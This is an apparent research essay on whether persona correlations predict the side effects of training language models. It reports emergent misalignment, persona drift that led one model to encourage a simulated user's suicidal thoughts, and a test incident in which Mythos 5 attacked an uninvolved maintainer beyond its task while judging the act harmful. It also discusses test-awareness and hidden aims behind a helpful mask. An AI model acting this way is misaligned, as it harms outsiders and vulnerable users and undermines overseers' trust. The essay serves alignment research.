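A correlation near 1 doesn't mean that one trait has a large effect on another. If kindness rises by exactly 0.1 points whenever honesty rises by 1 point, the correlation is perfect but the effect is small. When Sandhan and colleagues tried to lower extraversion with answers about a related trait, such as agreeableness, it fell by only 1 to 10 per cent of the maximum possible shift. It fell by up to 100 per cent of that maximum when they used answers about extraversion itself.

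*PERSONA* (2026) found a similarly small effect by changing a model's activations directly. The directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. Adding the nervousness direction raised carelessness by only 18 per cent as much as it raised nervousness, which is less than a third of the effect predicted by using 0.60 as the slope. The dark-trait training had a much larger side effect, raising psychopathy by more than Machiavellianism, the trait it targeted. So the size of the side effect depends on the traits, the method or both.

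*BIG5-CHAT* (2024) compared two methods of training Llama models on the same 100,000 short dialogues, in which one speaker was high or low on a Big Five trait. One method trained the model to imitate the dialogues. The other, direct preference optimization, also used the opposite kind of reply as an example of what to avoid. The table shows how many percentage points higher the larger model scored on reasoning and knowledge tests when it played someone high on a trait rather than low.

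| Trait | Imitation | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +4.0 | +10.9 |
| Extraversion | −1.1 | −12.7 |
| Agreeableness | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −2.5 | −20.6 |

In people, openness is the Big Five trait most closely related to intelligence, but it made little difference to the score under either method. Neuroticism lowered the score eight times as much under preference optimization as under imitation, and two traits raised it under one method and lowered it under the other, so no single human correlation could have predicted the results of both methods. Trained models did reproduce the human correlations between personality traits better than prompted models did, so a model can match people on a questionnaire and still differ from them in what else changes with a trait.

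The training method can determine whether a misaligned persona appears at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the model's activations shifted towards a misaligned persona. Training all the parameters on the same data did not produce this shift. Human data can't explain the difference, because they describe the traits, which were the same in both cases.

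### Personality directions inside the model

A developer could instead use the model's own representation of personality to predict which behaviours will change together. This works only if measurements taken before training are still useful afterwards. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers some evidence that they are. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found directions in models' activations for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and other characteristics, such as evil and flattery. These directions were arranged very similarly in well-behaved models and in versions that had developed emergent misalignment.

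Removing directions related to being good or bad towards others raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40 per cent, and amplifying them reduced it below 3 per cent. Directions taken from the original model also worked in the fine-tuned versions.

Removing a direction for evil might make a model worse because the Assistant normally sits well towards the good end of that direction, and removing the direction also removes whatever keeps the Assistant there.

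Costa and Vicente found that personas became less consistent after fine-tuning. This need not conflict with the results above, because a model could preserve how traits relate to each other and still become worse at playing any one character. A LessWrong post on persona corruption and role miscasting found that fine-tuning moved the default assistant further than other roles, mostly in a single direction. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the Assistant's traits more than it changed how traits relate to each other.

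Even stable directions may not give good forecasts. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five behavioural traits and found mainly one, a tendency to act rather than ask the user. It also found two directions that predicted their traits equally well, but adding only one of them changed the model's behaviour, so a direction can predict a trait without causing it. Aneja and colleagues intervened on their directions but did not test whether human correlations between traits predict the effects.

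### A test that could decide

An experiment could compare the rival predictions directly. Researchers would need to rate characters on about ten traits, based on what the characters do rather than how they describe themselves.

1. Run the story-writing test suggested earlier on a large base model, and rate every trait for each character. This gives the between-persona correlations.
2. Put some of the same characters in many situations. This gives the within-persona correlations.
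3. Train ten copies of the model, each on one trait, and measure how much the other nine change. This gives 90 results to forecast.
4. Forecast each result from human data, from the between-persona correlations, from the within-persona correlations and from how similar the training examples are to the test questions in wording.
5. Repeat the training with different methods, because the size of the side effects may depend on the method.

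The researchers should score direction and size separately. Each forecast should outperform the simple rule that good traits rise together, and it should predict which changes are largest, regardless of whether they are increases or decreases.

Trait pairs on which the forecasts disagree would be the most informative. Among the characters that GPT-4 invented for de Winter and colleagues, outgoing ones were less conscientious, the reverse of the pattern in people. If a base model's characters show the same difference, they predict that training the model to be outgoing will make it less conscientious, whereas the human data predict the opposite. Extraversion also went with psychopathy among GPT-4's characters but not in people.

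If human data predicted the sizes of the side effects well, developers could use existing surveys. If only the between-persona correlations did, developers would have to survey the model's personas instead. If the within-persona correlations predicted them well, that would suggest that training changes characters rather than selecting them. If similarity in wording predicted them best, the side effects would probably have little to do with personas.

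Mukherjee and colleagues have run this test for a single trait. They found a linear relationship between dangerous advice on one topic and dangerous advice on another, but its slope varied between models. After training on advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical advice was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four. If slopes differ this much for a single behaviour, predicting one trait from another will probably require measurements from the model in question.

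### Would the correlation survive strong optimization?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, accept that good behaviours seem to correlate in today's models. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They expect the correlation to make relatively weak AI systems more useful, but doubt it would make a superintelligence safe.

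Part of their objection is that an internal direction correlated with goodness is not the same as goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. The difference could be negligible among ordinary characters but enormous in a system that pursued the direction as far as possible.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a character's position on the direction is s and its true goodness is

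G = s − s²/10.

Among characters with positions spread evenly between −1 and 1, s and goodness G correlate at more than 0.99, so a survey of them would find almost no difference between the two. But G peaks at 2.5 when s is 5, returns to zero when s is 10 and falls to −20 when s is 20, which the correlation among ordinary characters does not predict.

One reply is that a developer doesn't have to push a model that far. If training selects a decent character from the existing population, the model stays in the range where the correlation holds. A decent person doesn't try to maximise a score for decency either. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning also helps keep the model in that range. This reply is good while the model's abilities and situation resemble those of the characters it learned from. It is much weaker for a superintelligence, whose choices would have few precedents in text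 and which might search for extreme outcomes by itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. Models take on different characters easily, and they think the machinery that chooses among those characters is what matters. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly answer this argument by showing that training on beneficial traits made their model harder to turn into a bad character. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

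The trait-trained model was also more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Its score on general misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The comparison model had also missed the ordinary reinforcement learning, which could explain some or all of the difference. These results suggest that training can make a good character more stable, but a character that resists a bad prompt might still change when a much more capable model faces situations unlike any in its training.

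## What can a population of personas say about one deployed assistant?

Suppose the population argument succeeds, and a developer correctly forecasts that honesty training will also make the Assistant more cautious. That forecast is about the Assistant's usual level of each trait, but the Assistant's safety depends on what it does in each conversation, including unusual ones.

### The gap between population and individual returns

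Correlations across personas don't predict how the Assistant's honesty and caution vary together from one conversation to the next, just as differences between typists don't predict what happens when one typist hurries.

In a hypothetical model, the honest characters also tend to be cautious. When the Assistant helps with code, it answers frankly and seldom adds warnings, so it scores 9 out of 10 for honesty and 4 for caution. When users ask about drug doses, it warns them repeatedly and holds back some of what it knows, so it scores 5 for honesty and 9 for caution. Its averages of 7 for honesty and 6.5 for caution may fit the pattern across characters, even though across its own conversations it is less honest when it is more cautious.

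A developer who monitors the Assistant needs to know how its behavior varies across conversations. If the Assistant has been unusually reckless in one conversation, the developer will want to know whether to distrust what it wrote there. Comparing different personas, such as pirates and librarians, won't answer that question.

Averages can also hide where the failures are. Two assistants might each deceive users in one conversation in a thousand, the first at random and the second whenever a user mentions shutting it down. A test that averages over conversations would give both the same score, although the second assistant is much more worrying.

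### How much does one assistant vary?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million questionnaire answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used one Big Five and one Dark Triad questionnaire, and put the questions in 250 random orders. In most of the experiments, each model always gave its most likely answer, so differences between runs came from the questionnaire, not chance.

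Changing the question order alone shifted the scores. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. That is modest for a single question, since a model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answers to different questions shifted independently, averaging nine of them would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.1.

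Larger models gave more consistent answers, but their average scores were also closer to the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary. Written reasoning made answers less consistent, even though the models assigned a higher probability to each answer they gave. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made answers more consistent in models with more than 50 billion parameters and less consistent in smaller ones. Answers varied less when models played a Buddhist monk than when they played the default assistant, so consistency seems to be a trait that differs between personas.

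Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Their evidence is too limited to support this conclusion, because every answer was a self-description. A spread in scores also can't show whether two traits rise and fall together, which the developer in the example needed to know.

Differences between conversations can be larger than differences between question orders. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the traits a model displays may vary with the topic and its standing instructions. Lu and colleagues tracked such changes inside their three models, whose default Assistant lies near one extreme of the persona map. They had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation.

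The models stayed close to their usual position on the Assistant Axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved well towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, which is called persona drift. All three models drifted, whichever of three language models played the user. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress.

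Drift seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message. Its content accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or an edit kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. A model may therefore return to its usual character once the subject changes, although users rarely change the subject at random.

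Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant makes models more dangerous by assigning them 275 roles and then making harmful requests. The models complied more often in roles further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was only part of the explanation, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the models complied more as the demon.

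These correlations are across assigned personas, so they don't establish that the Assistant becomes steadily more harmful as it drifts in an ordinary conversation. An intervention gives more direct evidence. When the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end of the axis, harmful replies to prompts built around a bad character fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of performance on tests of ability. The same limit reduced the harm in the conversation with the distressed user.

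If drift sometimes replaces the Assistant with another character, the covariance of two traits across all of a product's conversations has two parts:

Cov(A, B) = average covariance within each persona + covariance between the personas' averages.

Suppose honesty and caution each have a variance of 1 within a persona and a correlation of −0.20. In 5 per cent of conversations, the model writes as a different character whose averages are three points lower on both traits. The covariance within personas is −0.20, and the covariance between their averages is 0.05 × 0.95 × 3 × 3, or 0.43. The total is 0.23, so drift in 5 per cent of conversations changes the overall correlation from −0.20 to about +0.16.

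If the model's rare failures happen when it leaves its usual character, correlations between personas could therefore help forecast those failures, but not the Assistant's ordinary conduct.

### What a model judges and what it does

A failure in 2026 is harder to classify. In July, during a test of its cybersecurity skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

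*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5, when asked about the attack separately, often judged correctly that it would harm a real person and fell outside the task, but then carried it out in the same circumstances. Stronger evidence that the maintainer was real made this judgement more common but did not change the rate of attack. The model attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when its own summary of the task included an instruction not to.

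Within this model, judgement improved as the evidence grew but conduct stayed the same, so the covariance between them was zero, although a developer would hope to find good judgement and good conduct together. Among people, those who believe an act would hurt a stranger are presumably less likely to do it. A developer who relied on that pattern and tested only the model's judgement would have expected much better behaviour.

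Six of the seven models in this comparison, including models from OpenAI, showed the same gap. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, but its reasoning more often mentioned that the scenario might be an alignment test, so this result may not carry over to situations it treats as real.

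Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, and they observed no invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion. Both explanations are tentative because AISI lacked details of the training. The experiments were also simulated and covered only cybersecurity tasks.

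The population view fits either explanation. People talk themselves into things too, so the model may have been writing as a character who rationalises. Training may instead have selected one character for answering ethical questions and another for finishing tasks, which would violate the condition that training selects a single persona for all contexts. A survey of the model's opinions wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because it would measure only judgement.

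### Finished models as a second population

Researchers can study a population of finished assistants rather than the characters inside one model. OpenAI did this when it compared the alignment scores of 13 of its own models. Strong evidence suggests that assistants don't differ from one another as people do, so personality surveys are unlikely to describe which traits go together across products.

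In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score would reduce the typical error in guessing it by about 1.5 per cent. Four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another, so the questionnaire barely distinguished them.

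The models differ much more in their behaviour than in their questionnaire answers. In AISI's wider set of simulated cybersecurity tasks, the share of runs in which a model carried an attack on an outsider to its final stage ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across eight models. The questionnaire may have found little difference because it measured the wrong things.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined what the differences on questionnaires consist of. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and described each answer as

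answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and b is response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the question. The value of k is +1 for items such as "I worry about things" and −1 for opposites such as "I keep my cool". The trait therefore moves the answers to such a pair in opposite directions, while bias moves both in the same direction.

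An anxious person who answers 4 to an anxiety item and 2 to a reverse-scored one, on a five-point scale, gets a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to both gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. Across the Big Five, bias explained 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models. Five models each gave the same answer to all 300 items.

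Among the open models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, the bias toward agreeing with opposite statements declined only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models showed less of this bias, but still more than an average person on most traits. Sühr and colleagues had already found it in three earlier models.

Like the halo effect, response bias can make unrelated traits appear to correlate. Suppose two scales measure unrelated traits using only items worded in the same direction, and bias accounts for 85 per cent of the differences between models' scores on each. The scores would correlate at 0.85. If bias accounted for 12 per cent, roughly the human figure, the correlation would be 0.12. Someone comparing finished models on such scales might conclude that honest assistants are also kind, when the correlation only showed that some assistants agree with questionnaire items more than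 others do.

Selection might explain part of this pattern. If every developer chooses a similar helpful character, finished assistants will differ less in their traits than the personas they came from. Suppose traits have a variance of 1 across personas and bias has a variance of 0.5. Bias then makes up a third of the total variance. If selection cuts the trait variance to 0.1, the bias share rises to 83 per cent, although the variance of bias is still 0.5.

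If training selects for agreeable, conscientious characters, models should score near the desirable end of each trait, but Meyer and colleagues found that most scored near the midpoint. Many of these models were probably responding more to the format of the questions than to their content. However, Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that training had shifted scores towards desirable traits. Both selection and question format may affect the scores, in different proportions in different models.

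A wider range of questionnaires gives a similar result. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires covering personality, empathy, values, well-being and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for dimensions shared across the scores. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the next for 12.0 per cent. This is compatible with the finding that models hardly differ on the Big Five, because the component shows how differences between models are correlated across questionnaires, whatever their size.

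Models at one end of the component were more likely to claim feelings, sensations and other inner experiences, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. This doesn't correspond to a familiar human trait, and Plisiecki and colleagues named it the Pinocchio dimension. Their interpretation is partial, since six properties of the questions, rated by people, explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how closely the questions followed the component. They suggest that the dimension may come from post-training, in which companies teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human.

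Models from the same company could score very differently. The 50 models ranged from about −10 to +8 on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5. So a developer can't assume that even its own previous model's score will predict the next one's.

### A questionnaire made for models

These failures might occur because the questions were written for people. A chatbot can't be talkative at parties, for example. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

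The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. Each of its five factors had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and the same factors reappeared when Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. On the same five traits, 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language-model judges rated all the replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

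| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to the human ratings. Guardedness, the trait closest to caution, is the clearest case because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, although the models' self-ratings for it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the word count of their replies.

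With 25 models, the figures for individual traits are imprecise, but the 95 per cent interval for the average ran only from −0.07 to 0.18. Questions written for people therefore can't fully explain the gap between self-report and behaviour. The first row also shows a risk in using one language model to check another. On responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people, so researchers who used only model judges would have found the questionnaire convincing.

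The population argument concerns the characters inside one model, not the products of different companies, so these results don't directly refute it. They do show that a developer can't survey the assistants already on the market and use the correlations between them to predict how the next one will behave. They also weaken the factor studies of simulated personas, because most of those studies relied on the kind of questionnaire answers that Contreras found uninformative about finished models.

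### Could something other than a persona drive the assistant?

So far we have assumed that some persona, either the Assistant or a character that replaces it, is responsible for what a model writes. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views about where an assistant's aims could come from.

| View | Source of the aims | What a full knowledge of the Assistant would leave out |
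|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the personas, which the model simulates neutrally | Little or nothing |
| Router | The personas, plus a simple mechanism that chooses among them | Which persona will appear |
| Actor | Another persona, which plays the Assistant | The actor's own aims, if they affect the performance |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant is a character | Where the story is going |
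| Shoggoth | The model itself | The aims that finally matter |

The operating system view resembles janus's account of the model as a simulator that doesn't share its characters' aims. On this view, a developer who understood the personas would understand the assistant. The shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, represents the opposite view, that the model has its own aims, which may be quite unlike a person's, and the Assistant is a mask. Such a model could write as a kind and honest character for years and then stop. Correlations between personas would describe the masks rather than the model's own aims.

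The views in between would weaken the population argument in more limited ways. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue an aim that none of its characters has. Between-persona correlations might still describe each character correctly, but the developer would need to study the switching separately.

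On the actor view, a persona that plays the Assistant could slip its own aims into the part, as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince call for higher pay for actors. A faithful actor would not do this. On the narrative view, the Assistant might be sincerely helpful and still be a character in a story about a helpful machine that becomes harmful.

Marks and colleagues think the existing evidence does little to decide between these views. Outside the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly write like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file. If the model had strong aims of its own, one might expect them to appear in such text too.

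Other results count against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The model was therefore writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a request for help with mass harm, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, whereas its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

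The model may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. A milder explanation is that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. Leakage alone would matter for the population argument, because post-training would then have changed many personas instead of choosing one.

### Would more reinforcement learning weaken the population view?

There are two main reasons to expect personas to account for most of an assistant's behaviour. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has rather than teach it new ones. Second, if a model can already write as a helpful, knowledgeable person, training is likely to reuse that ability before it builds something else, because reusing it is an easy way to produce the responses trainers want.

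Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the first reason more than the second. Programs have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. Their moves are aimed at winning but don't come from a persona. With enough such training, a language model might also acquire ways of pursuing goals that don't come from any character in its training text. Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning teaches. Marks and colleagues cite one in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

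The second reason would weaken if developers began to train models for work unlike anything that characters in the text do, such as interpreting raw data from industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. But each new training corpus contains more writing about earlier AI assistants, which gives later models a richer character to draw on, even for tasks that no human has done.

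In reply to the worry, Marks and colleagues say they did not find that persona selection became a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. They add that it could still become substantially less useful. By their own account, their assessment is an intuitive judgement, not a measurement, and it comes from researchers who already found the idea helpful.

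The Mythos 5 case came later and involved the kind of long task that heavy reinforcement learning prepares a model to do. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing the task contributed to the behaviour, though they call their evidence indirect. A drive to finish tasks that overrides the Assistant's own judgement could come from outside any persona, or it could equally belong to an overeager character, a type common in fiction and in workplaces. To test whether the population view becomes less useful as reinforcement learning continues, a developer could save copies of a model at several stages and check whether correlations across its personas become worse at predicting what each further stage changes.
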